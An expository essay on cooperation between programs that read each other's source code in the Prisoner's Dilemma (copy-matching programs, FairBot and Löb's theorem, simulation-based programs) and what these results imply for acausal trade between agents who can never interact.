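# Cooperation between programs that read each other's code, and what it shows about acausal trade

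## The two settings and what each lets an agent know

Acausal trade is a proposed form of cooperation between agents who cannot affect or signal to each other, in which each acts on what it infers about the other. The proposal belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and no party to such a trade could confirm that it took place. A neighbouring part of game theory has a firmer result, a proof that two computer programs can cooperate in a game where self-interest ordinarily rules out cooperation, provided each program reads the other's source code before it acts. The two ideas sound alike and grew out of the same puzzle.

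### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The puzzle is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) concerns caps. Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one; Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one. Each must either keep the cap or hand it over, without knowing what the other will do. Suppose that a player's own cap is worth 1 to them and the other cap is worth 3. A swap then leaves each player with 3, and two refusals leave each with 1. If only one of them gives, the giver ends with 0 and the taker with 4. Subtracting 1 from every figure, so that "nothing happens" counts as zero, gives what can be called the standard payoffs (Rose's number comes first in each cell):

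| | Bill cooperates (gives) | Bill defects (keeps) |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates (gives)** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Rose defects (keeps)** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Bill gives his cap, Rose gets 3 by keeping hers and 2 by giving it. If Bill keeps his, she gets 0 by keeping hers and −1 by giving it. Keeping is better by 1 in both cases, so she does not have to guess what Bill will do or even know which cap he likes. The same is true for Bill.

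A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player would gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is one, since a player who alone switches to cooperating drops from 0 to −1. In each of the other three outcomes, at least one player cooperates and would gain 1 by defecting instead. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves both players with 0 when both could have had 2.

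It matters that Rose and Bill play only once, because if they met repeatedly, each could punish the other's refusal in the next round. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who are usually credited with discovering the game, had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the players did not defect in every round. John Nash pointed out in his comments on their draft that this left open what would be rational in a single round. The single round is the hard case, and it is the relevant one for agents who will never meet.

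### An argument for cooperating anyway

Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who each know the other to be rational should be able to cooperate even in a single round. J. V. Howard later explained the idea by comparing the players to two good students who get the same answer to the same sum. If two players, Rose and Bill, are equally rational and face the same problem, Bill will make the same decision as Rose. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then possible, and both players do better if they cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning superrationality and held that knowing the other player has similar ability is enough to support it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) recount this history in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and describe Hofstadter's claim as highly controversial.

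Much of the controversy is about how one should choose. Under causal decision theory, one should choose by what one's act would cause. Under evidential decision theory, one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. The two usually agree, but they differ in a case discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where the other player is an exact replica of oneself, bound to make the same move. A causal decision theorist defects, because the choice has no effect on the replica and defecting is better by 1 whatever the replica does. An evidential decision theorist cooperates, because cooperating indicates a payoff of 2 and defecting indicates a payoff of 0. Both views still have committed defenders.

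In the 1980s, Ken Binmore raised a different objection to the argument from likeness. He argued that a rational player should be able to deal with opponents who think differently and should exploit their mistakes. He suggested that if the players are modeled as computing machines, the game can be assumed to begin with an exchange of their code. Binmore still thought cooperation was irrational, but others found that exchanging code made cooperation possible. Writers on acausal trade instead kept the idea of inferring what the other player will do and applied it to players who have no contact.

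### Program games

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and then chooses an action. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the procedure for two players. Each program runs with the text of the other as its input, and the two resulting actions determine the players' payoffs. If a program might run forever, the game also needs a rule for that case, such as counting failure to finish as defection.

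Here is a program that Rose might submit:

```
if the other program is identical to this one: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

R. Preston McAfee (in 1984) and Howard (in 1988) each found a program of this sort, and Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) later named the general idea. If Rose and Bill submit the same program of this sort, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If Rose submits any other program while Bill's stays the same, his program finds a mismatch and defects, so she gets at most 0. The pair of matching programs is a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by submitting a different program while the other's stays fixed.

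The caps are worth the same as before, but Rose's choice of program now affects what Bill's program does, because his program reads hers. A causal decision theorist who expects Bill to submit the copy-matching program therefore has an ordinary reason to submit it too, and needs no view about replicas.

She does have to expect it, though. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that every pure equilibrium of the original game reappears in the program game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that ignore their input and defect are therefore also a program equilibrium. So the copy-matching program proves that self-interested players can sustain cooperation in a single round, but not that they will settle on it.

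The program is also brittle. If Bill writes the same rule in slightly different words, the texts no longer match and both sides defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) illustrates this with two near-identical versions from different communities. Later work avoids the problem with programs that examine what the opponent will do instead of how its code is written. Some run the opponent, and others search for a proof that it will cooperate.

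### Acausal trade

Suppose two civilisations are so far apart that light from one will never reach the other. The first values wild oceans wherever they exist, and the second values old songs in the same way. The second has oceans it could leave alone, and the first has songs it could preserve. A civilisation that does this favour loses 1 and the other gains 3, so if both do it, each gains 2 overall. These are the same payoffs as with the caps.

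The civilisations cannot propose the bargain to each other, and the first will never learn whether the second spared its oceans. If the second did, the first gains only in the sense that the universe contains more of what it values. The LessWrong forum's wiki entry *Acausal Trade* adds that the agents cannot count on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement, and may have no direct evidence of each other's existence.

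Acausal trade requires both parties to care about places they can never reach. According to the entry, people already do, since they are troubled by the suffering of strangers in distant countries and of people long dead. That seems right about humans, but human sympathies are weak evidence about what the other party cares about.

It is harder to explain why the first civilisation should preserve its songs. On the LessWrong account, each agent knows that the other can "somehow" predict its behaviour very well, and will cooperate or defect to match. The account depends on this ability but leaves it vague. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives a more specific description of acausal trade, in which agents negotiate and enforce a cooperative outcome by simulating one another. He thinks that probably only superhuman AI systems could do this. He studies a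 related idea that requires less of the agents, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which is the proposal to benefit distant agents' values because one's own choice is evidence that similar agents do likewise. ECL relies on agents reasoning alike, much as in Howard's comparison with the students, rather than on simulation. Treutlein does not think that any principled line separates ECL from acausal trade, since in both cases an agent has to work out what another will do while the other is working out the same thing about it.

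### Five things the program game grants

An agent in the position of either civilisation would be glad of the information that the program game supplies without comment.

| Grant | In the program game | For an isolated agent |
|---|---|---|
| The counterpart's exact code | Each program receives the full text of the other | No text, only a guess at how such an agent might reason |
| A guarantee that this code chooses the action | The text that one program reads is the text that the computer runs | No means of checking that the counterpart will act as its supposed reasoning implies |
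| A known formal system with enough computing power | Programs that rely on proofs search for them in a fixed logic, with room to find the ones they need | No knowledge of which logic the counterpart uses, how far it can search, or whether it reasons by proof at all |
| Known payoffs | Both players know what each outcome is worth to each of them | Estimates of what unseen agents value and of what they are able to do |
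| One identified counterpart | The opponent is whoever submitted the other program | Probabilities spread over many possible agents, any of which may not exist |

Even ordinary programs may not have access to each other's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a "strong descriptive assumption" and point out that in practice one system may be able to question another without seeing inside it, or may know only that the same company made both. Some program games include uncertainty when players choose their programs. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), a player has only a probability distribution over the programs the other player might submit. Once the programs run, however, each can read the other's actual code, which the two civilisations can never do.

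The guarantee that the code chooses the action is easy to overlook because a computer provides it automatically. Tennenholtz traces it to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Bill's program reads the same code that acts for Rose, so she cannot show one rule and follow another. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, want the theory to cover human institutions too, such as companies that read each other's bylaws. They stipulate that each side sees the other's true operating procedure, though real companies sometimes depart from their bylaws. For a civilisation, it is not clear which document, if any, would serve as the code.

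The third grant needs two definitions. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for proofs, such as Peano Arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. It is sound if it proves only true statements. A program can then rely on any proof it finds. Finding a proof takes computing power, and Critch and colleagues give an example in which the amount available changes the outcome. Their program cooperates unless it finds a proof, within a set number of characters, that its opponent will defect. Against a program that always defects, a limit of ten characters is too short for even this simple proof, so their program cooperates and, at the standard payoffs, gets −1. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof, defects and gets 0.

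Rose needs to know Bill's payoffs to offer him a swap, though she could defect without knowing them. The civilisation with the songs has a harder task, because it must work out that somebody somewhere wants songs preserved, and roughly how much, before it can consider cooperating. Treutlein separates models with complete information, in which everyone knows who the players are, what they can do and what they value, from models without it. He starts with complete information because it is simpler, but says that models without it suit ECL better.

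Treutlein replaces the one identified counterpart with a large population of agents of different types, each type standing for a set of values and a situation. An agent's expected gain then depends on its posterior beliefs, the probabilities it gives to the various types after taking its own situation and character into account. It expects nothing from a type to which it gives no probability. The LessWrong entry makes a similar proposal, that an agent should do favours for possible partners in proportion to the chance that they exist.

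Not every result about program games uses all five grants. The copy-matching program compares two texts and proves nothing, so it needs the exact code but not the formal system. Programs that search for proofs tolerate differences in wording, but they need a logic and the computing power to use it. Losing one grant may break a result that survives the loss of another, so the grants have to be removed one at a time to see which results hold up. Acausal trade has to work without any of them, so the final question is whether any result remains that two civilisations out of each other's reach could use.

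## How programs that read each other's code come to cooperate

Most of what game theorists know about cooperation in program games comes from three programs. One compares the other program's text with its own, one searches for a proof about what the other program will do, and one runs the other program and copies its move. At the standard payoffs, each sustains mutual cooperation when both players submit it, but the three results rely on different assumptions. Whether a result still holds without one of its assumptions depends on where the proof uses that assumption.

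### Comparing texts

The copy-matching program needs its own text to compare with the other program's. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) describes Tennenholtz's model as giving each program the code of both players. If a program isn't given its own code, the programmer can use quining, a technique for writing a program that reproduces its own text.

Two copies of the program form an equilibrium because Rose gets 2 if her text matches Bill's and at most 0 if it does not. Bill's program compares the two texts character by character. A match ensures that Rose's program acts as his does only if the code she shows is guaranteed to choose her action. Otherwise, she could show his program the matching text, let another program act for her, and get 3 by defecting. The argument needs only one fact about the payoffs, that each player prefers mutual cooperation to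 mutual defection. It also assumes a single opponent whose text the program can read. It uses no formal system, and comparing two texts takes very little computing power.

In episode 49 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld gives two examples of small differences that break the match. One player might type an extra space, or write "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" where the other put the cooperate case first. Either difference leaves both players with 0. Rose could then gain by switching to Bill's text, so the mismatched pair is not an equilibrium. But if Bill switches to hers at the same time, the programs still differ.

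Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text for their programs. Otherwise, they might give their programs a list of acceptable texts, but Barasz and colleagues point out that someone must work out in advance which programs on the list will cooperate back. A looser comparison of texts is riskier. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which some programs only checked whether the opponent's text contained a particular word. He thinks the winning program contained the right words but defected.

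### What copy-matching can sustain

The same device can enforce many other bargains. Tennenholtz proved this as a folk theorem, the game theorists' name for a result that describes all the payoffs players can reach in equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, states that a list of payoffs, one for each player, can be achieved in an equilibrium of the program game if and only if it is feasible and individually rational.

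Payoffs are *feasible* if the players can obtain them, on average, by each choosing a strategy and randomising independently of the others. They are *individually rational* if each player gets at least their minimax value, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. The theorem also restricts the programs players may submit, so that none runs forever. According to Fortnow, Tennenholtz allowed only "loop-free" programs.

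At the standard payoffs, a player gains 3 when the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating. If Rose cooperates with probability *r* and Bill with probability *b*, Rose gets 3*b* − *r* on average and Bill gets 3*r* − *b*. The minimax value is 0 for both, because a player whose opponent defects does best by defecting too. So, by the theorem, any pair of probabilities that gives both players at least 0 on average yields equilibrium payoffs.

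| Rose cooperates | Bill cooperates | Rose gets | Bill gets | Can an equilibrium give these payoffs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | always | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| half the time | half the time | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| always | one time in three | 0 | 2⅔ | Yes |
| never | never | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| always | never | −1 | 3 | No |

To enforce the outcome in the third row, both players submit the same text, which sets out both parts. If the texts match, Rose's program cooperates and Bill's cooperates one time in three. If they don't match, a program running this text defects. Rose gains nothing from this arrangement, but she cannot gain by leaving it.

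The lopsided row shows how little the theorem settles, since under it self-interested players can sustain a very unfair bargain in the same way as a fair one. Knowing the payoffs also matters more here than in plain copy-matching, because whoever writes the program has to know what each bargain is worth to both players and what threat will hold them to it.

### Searching for a proof

The program that searches for a proof is called FairBot:

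```
search for a proof in PA that the other program cooperates with this one
if there is such a proof: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Critch and colleagues call FairBot DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". FairBot cooperates with a program that ignores its input and cooperates, because there is an easy proof that the program will cooperate. It defects against a program that always defects, because a proof of cooperation would exist only if Peano arithmetic proved something false.

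Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is much less obvious, because Rose's cooperates if PA proves that Bill's does, and Bill's cooperates if PA proves that Rose's does. It seems just as consistent for neither to find a proof and both to defect as for both to find proofs and cooperate. Slepnev's argument depends on a theorem of mathematical logic.

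**Löb's theorem.** The notation □φ means "PA proves φ". If PA proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true"), then PA proves φ.

Anyone who trusts PA will accept "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for every φ. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. When φ is the false statement 0 = 1, □φ → φ means that PA does not prove 0 = 1 and is therefore consistent. So if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

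One can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's, which holds for systems that extend PA as well:

1. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to PA as a new axiom.
2. The enlarged system proves that PA does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true.
3. If the new axiom led to a contradiction, PA would have a proof of φ. So the enlarged system has in effect proved that it is itself consistent.
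4. By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. The new axiom therefore does lead to a contradiction, and PA proves φ.

Suppose the two FairBots are the same program, and let φ be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If φ is provable in PA, FairBot's code finds a proof and cooperates, so φ is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ.

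Barasz and colleagues also give a longer version that does not assume the programs are identical. Let A be "Rose's program cooperates with Bill's" and B be "Bill's program cooperates with Rose's". PA proves each line of the following table.

| | Statement | Reason | Grants used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A, and □A → B | Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does | Exact code; the code chooses the action; both programs search in PA |
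| 2 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Combine the two halves of line 1 | Known formal system |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of both statements gives a proof of each | Known formal system |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Line 3 followed by line 2 | Known formal system |
| 5 | A and B | Löb's theorem applied to line 4 | Known formal system |

The table shows only that PA proves the two programs cooperate. They actually cooperate because Rose's program finds PA's proof of B and Bill's finds the proof of A. Searching for these proofs takes computing power. Since no procedure can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, a FairBot that can actually be run has to stop searching at some maximum proof length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that such FairBots still cooperate with each other if the limit is large enough. According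 to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, Duclaux and colleagues have also machine-checked cooperation by Löb's theorem.

Only line 1 depends on the programs Rose and Bill wrote. Any two programs that satisfy it will cooperate, so the players can use different wording or programming languages, and under some conditions even different formal systems.

The default action determines which of the two consistent-looking outcomes occurs. The previous section described a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Although this program looks more generous than FairBot, it defects against a copy of itself if both have enough computing power. In that game, a proof that it defects would make it defect, so the statement "it defects" satisfies the condition of Löb's theorem, and both copies find a proof of it.

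### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

A program is *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. At the standard payoffs, a player who submits an unexploitable program never gets −1. A program that always cooperates is exploitable, but the copy-matching program is unexploitable because it cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates back.

FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound. It cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates, and if PA is sound, the opponent does. If FairBot searched for proofs in an unsound system, it might find a "proof" that a defector cooperates and end up with −1. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a FairBot that used one would cooperate with every opponent.

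The proof that two FairBots cooperate did not use soundness, the assumption that whatever the programs prove is true. It needed only that a proof of cooperation exists and that the programs find it. FairBot's protection against defectors does depend on soundness, but it takes less computing power. Two FairBots must search far enough to find the proof of cooperation, whereas Critch and colleagues show that nobody can exploit FairBot however short the proofs it checks, because it defects when it finds no proof.

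Because FairBot is unexploitable, a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. If Bill submits FairBot, Rose cannot get 3, because that would require his program to cooperate while hers defects. Her next best payoff is 2, which she gets by submitting FairBot too. This is the first step of the argument that uses the payoffs. It also relies again on the guarantee that the submitted code chooses the action, because FairBot's proof is about Rose's code and protects Bill only if that code chooses her action.

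FairBot has two drawbacks. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting, which led Barasz and colleagues to design a stricter program, PrudentBot. It also depends on proving things about its opponent, which may be impractical. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives the example of a large neural network, where a program could have the network's full text without being able to prove much about what it will do.

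### Running the opponent

A program that cannot prove anything about its opponent may still be able to run it. The obvious idea is to run the other program with one's own program as its input and copy whatever it does. When two such programs meet, Rose's runs Bill's, which runs Rose's, which runs Bill's, and neither ever acts. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends this regress by adding one line:

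```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the other program with this one as its input, and copy its action
```

Here ε is a small positive number that the programmer chooses.

Suppose both players submit this program. Rose's program either cooperates outright or runs Bill's, which either cooperates outright or runs Rose's, and so on. Each program in the chain ends it with probability ε. The chance that the chain continues past *n* programs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows. With ε = 0.1, the chain averages 10 programs and passes 50 about once in 200 games. The last program cooperates, the one that ran it copies that action, and so on back to the start. Both programs therefore cooperate every time, even if ε is tiny.

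Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating in the first round of a repeated game and then copying the opponent's previous move. The players meet only once, so the simulated runs take the place of earlier rounds.

To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose that Bill submits the program and Rose submits anything she likes. Let *r* be the probability that her program cooperates with his. His program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies a run of hers, so it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*r*. His cooperation is worth 3 to her and hers costs her 1, so on average she gets

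3[ε + (1 − ε)*r*] − *r* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*r*.

If ε is below 2/3, the number multiplying *r* is positive, and Rose does best with a program that always cooperates with Bill's. She then gets 2, the same as if she submitted Bill's program. At ε = 2/3 her choice makes no difference, and above that she should defect. Defecting earns her 0.3 instead of 2 when ε = 0.1, but 2.7 when ε = 0.9, because Bill's program then cooperates so often without checking hers. The players can choose different values of ε. Oesterheld's result requires both values to be at most 2/3 and at least one to be above 0, since one player's program is enough to end the chain.

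The program's code contains no payoffs, but whoever chooses ε has to know something about them. If each player gained 1.1 from the other's cooperation and still lost 1 by cooperating, the same calculation would put the limit on ε at 1/11.

Unlike FairBot, this program uses no formal system. It only runs the other program's code, so a copy that nobody could read would work just as well. The guarantee that the code chooses the action matters here for a new reason. The simulated run has to be a fair sample of what the opponent really does. Rose would gain from a program that cooperates when Bill's program simulates it and defects in the real game, but she cannot write one, because her program receives the same input in both cases.

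Unlike FairBot, the simulating program is slightly exploitable. Against a program that always defects, it still cooperates with probability ε, so with ε = 0.1 it gets −0.1 on average, where FairBot gets 0. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains of simulations longer.

The assumption of a single opponent matters because a program that simulated two opponents would start two chains of simulations, each of which could start two more. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calculates that if all three players submitted such a program with ε = 0.1, the program would finish at most one time in nine.

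### Mixing the two methods

Oesterheld shows that Rose and Bill also cooperate when Rose submits the simulating program and Bill submits FairBot. If PA proves that Rose's program cooperates, then Bill's cooperates, by the definition of FairBot. If Bill's program cooperates, so does Rose's, since it either cooperates outright or copies his. Together, these steps show that PA proves "if it is provable that Rose's program cooperates, then it does". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that Rose's program cooperates, so both programs cooperate.

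Critch and colleagues describe a variant of FairBot that searches for a proof of a weaker statement, "if I cooperate, the other program will too". This statement is true of the simulating program because that program copies its opponent's move, so the variant can cooperate with it without relying on Löb's theorem. The copy-matching program defects against all of these programs.

This is a large gain over copy-matching in what the literature calls robustness. Oesterheld admits in the interview with Filan that robustness has no formal definition comparable to that of Nash equilibrium. The theorems cover particular pairs of programs, and the claim that such programs would also cooperate with whatever program a stranger might write rests partly on intuition.

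### Which payoffs simulation can reach

The folk theorem relied on programs comparing their texts. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (AAAI 2025) examines how much of the theorem still holds when programs can only run one another.

Its programs also handle several opponents. Each program first draws a random number *T*, its "time step". If *T* is 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs at earlier time steps, by controlling the random numbers they receive, and chooses its action based on what they did. The process has to end because the time step falls with every simulation.

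If the programs all read the same sequence of random numbers, they can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax value. More payoffs are feasible than without the shared numbers, because the players can use them to coordinate their choices. But shared randomness is an additional assumption beyond the five in the program game, and two civilisations that had never been in contact would have no obvious way to agree on a source of it.

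Without shared randomness, programs are less able to enforce agreements, because a program can make its cheating hard to detect. Suppose a program deviates from the agreed action with probability *d*. It can base this choice on a random number that stays the same throughout another program's simulations, so that it deviates in all of those runs or in none. The other program's chance of catching the deviation is then at most *d*, however many simulations it runs. The other players' programs draw their own random numbers, so they may punish the program when it has kept to the agreement and fail to punish it when it has deviated.

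The paper's characterisation of the payoffs these particular programs can reach follows from this, and it covers all but borderline cases. Suppose one player deviates from the agreed strategies with probability *d*, and each of the others independently switches, also with probability *d*, to a punishment suited to that deviation. The programs can sustain the agreed payoffs in equilibrium if the others have punishments that leave the deviator worse off for every such deviation, but not if some deviation benefits the deviator whatever the punishments are.

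In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, nothing important is lost. If Rose should always cooperate and instead defects with probability *d*, she gains *d*, but Bill's program defects in response with probability close to *d*, and she loses nearly 3*d*. The paper proves more generally that if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, simulation can reach all feasible payoffs that are strictly individually rational. The caps and the civilisations' favours with oceans and songs both have this form. So if the two civilisations could run each other's decision procedures, simulation could support any split of the gains that left both better off.

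These programs do not sustain cooperation in every game. In one of the paper's examples, Rose has $3, which she can keep or send to Bill. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Bill can either keep it all or be fair and return $4, leaving himself $2. If Bill's program keeps everything with a small probability *d*, he gains about 4*d*. Rose's program catches him with probability *d* and keeps the $3, which costs him about 2*d*. Bill gains on balance, so the fair outcome is not an equilibrium for these programs.

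A different pair of programs can make it work. Bill submits a program that is always fair and simulates nobody. Rose submits one that runs Bill's program twice, with fresh random numbers each time, and sends the money only if both runs are fair. Running Bill's program twice is easy because it doesn't run any other program. If Bill switched to a program that was greedy with probability *d*, he would get 2 − 6*d*² + 4*d*³ on average, which is below 2 for any *d* above 0.

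That remedy does not always work. In another example, three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the other two cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. But if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. Copy-matching programs can therefore protect the even split, because if one pirate's program doesn't match, the other two hire lawyers and the deviator gets 9 instead of 10.

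Suppose the programs rely on simulation, without shared random numbers, and one pirate's program defects three times in four. Each of the others catches this at most three times in four, and both have to catch it for punishment by lawyers to work. The deviating pirate gets 10.75 on average, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, the average is still about 10.66. The paper proves that programs can't sustain the even split here if they use one another's code only by running it and don't threaten to run forever. It leaves open exactly which payoffs such programs can reach in general.

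## Why the counterpart must respond to one's choice

In a program game, Bill's program reads Rose's, so she loses his cooperation if she submits a program that defects. Her choice causally affects his program's move, so even a causal decision theorist can have reason to submit a cooperative program.

Rose's influence ends before either program acts. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* illustrates this with two FairBots that run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. Bill's FairBot decides to cooperate after proving that Rose's will cooperate, but before Rose's has printed anything, so her printout can't affect his. Rose's FairBot still can't collect 3 by printing "defect", because its text determines what it prints. A program that printed "defect" would have a different text, and Bill's FairBot would have found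 no proof that it cooperates. The causal benefit of cooperating came earlier, when Bill's program received the text.

The two civilisations are like the machines in separate rooms, except that nobody delivered anything to either of them beforehand. If the first civilisation resolves for centuries to preserve its songs and then lets them decay, the second receives nothing that reflects the change, and its oceans are no better or worse off.

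### How much response is enough

Let *p* be the probability that the counterpart cooperates if the agent does, and *q* the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. At the standard payoffs, the counterpart's cooperation is worth 3 to the agent and the agent's own costs 1. On average the agent gets 3*p* − 1 by cooperating and 3*q* by defecting, so cooperating is better when

3(*p* − *q*) > 1, or *p* − *q* > 1/3.

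The difference *p* − *q* is the counterpart's *responsiveness*, meaning how much more likely it is to cooperate if the agent cooperates than if the agent defects.

| Counterpart | *p* | *q* | Responsiveness | Cooperating gets | Defecting gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot, facing another FairBot or a defector | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Simulating program with ε = 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.3 |
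| Matches the agent's choice 9 times in 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Matches the agent's choice 6 times in 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Cooperates 19 times in 20 regardless | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.85 | 2.85 |

The simulating program's responsiveness is 1 − ε, which exceeds 1/3 when ε is below 2/3, the limit found earlier by another route.

In the last row, the counterpart is almost certain to cooperate, and the agent does best by defecting. So confidence that the counterpart will cooperate is no reason to cooperate, unless that confidence would drop if the agent defected.

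A high rate of agreement is not enough either. Two strangers who each defect nine times in ten, independently, make the same choice 82% of the time, but each has zero responsiveness to the other's choice. The matching has to hold whichever choice the agent makes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which an opponent is guaranteed to match one's move 90% of the time. With the standard payoffs, cooperating against an opponent of this kind is better on average only if the opponent matches more than two times in three.

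The less a player gives up by cooperating, the less responsive the counterpart has to be. If cooperating means giving up *c* and the other side's cooperation brings *b*, responsiveness has to exceed *c*/*b*. The philosopher David Lewis reached an equivalent condition in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), using a game in which each prisoner may take $1,000, and declining it gives the other prisoner $1,000,000. He treated each prisoner's choice as a prediction of the other's and averaged its reliability after cooperation and after defection. This average, (*p* + 1 − *q*)/2, has to exceed (1 + *c*/*b*)/2. The threshold is 0.5005 with his sums of money, barely better than a coin toss, and 2/3 with the standard payoffs.

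### Copies

How one reads the "if" in the definitions of *p* and *q* hardly matters in a program game, but for isolated agents it determines whether responsiveness can differ from zero. On a causal reading, *q* is the chance that the counterpart would cooperate if the agent were made to defect while everything the agent cannot affect stayed the same. The agent cannot affect the counterpart, so *p* equals *q* and responsiveness is zero. On an evidential reading, *p* and *q* are the chances that the counterpart cooperates given what the agent chose. These can differ without either agent influencing the other, provided that their choices are correlated. Isolated agents exchange no messages, so the correlation has to come from some similarity between their decision processes.

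The extreme case is a counterpart that is an exact copy of oneself. Causal reasoners defect against it, while evidential reasoners cooperate. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe psychological twins in separate rooms who know that they reason the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and only $1,000 if both defect, as two causal reasoners would.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a third view, functional decision theory. It treats an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function, and the agent asks which output would have the best results. Her twin computes the same function, so if she imagines the function producing "cooperate", she has to imagine her twin cooperating too.

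*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses a version of the game in which the player can see that the opponent has identical source code, to bring out subtleties in the definition of causality. One is whether the player chooses only a move or the code itself. The move changes nothing that the opponent can see, but the opponent might see a change to the code, which would make the situation something like a program game.

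### Reasoners who are merely alike

A civilisation has no reason to expect that an exact copy of itself exists but wants different things. The argument for acausal trade therefore has to work for counterparts that are less alike, and Hofstadter's superrationality was an attempt to base the argument on rationality alone.

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) compares the players, as Howard did, to pupils solving the same arithmetic problem. He applies the comparison even when the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes on the table. A child who is about to write 49 for 507 divided by 13, but checks and writes 39, changes their belief about what the other envelopes contain without believing that the digits inside have changed.

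The argument requires every player to be rational and to rely on the others being rational, on their relying on everyone else's rationality, and so on without end.

Hofstadter ran a prisoner's dilemma with twenty friends, who each sent him a single choice, C (cooperate) or D (defect), to be played against all the others. In each pairing, mutual cooperation paid each player $3 and mutual defection $1, while a lone defector got $5 and a lone cooperator nothing. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. The cooperators he quotes did not use his argument for cooperating. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector.

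Scott Buresh, who gave the most instructive answer, assumed that the others were thinking as he was. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, so he predicted that about a third of the group would cooperate and decided that he should defect. His forecast was good, since six of the twenty cooperated. But he treated that fraction as fixed whatever he chose, which made *p* and *q* equal. Hofstadter thinks he should also have asked what the others would do if reasoning like his ended in cooperation.

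Hofstadter later wished his letter had stressed the players' rationality. Because it did not, the result does not refute a claim about ideal reasoners. But it suggests that bright people from one circle of friends are far from that ideal, and civilisations with no shared history might be further still.

In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher argues that it can make sense to act for the sake of something one's act does not cause. Suppose that physics is deterministic, and consider a property that a past state of the universe has if and only if its laws lead from that state to Drescher raising his right hand a billion years later. By raising his hand now, he makes it the case that the universe had the property, although he changes nothing about the past. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who solves the problem correctly can expect another correct solver to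 reach the same answer.

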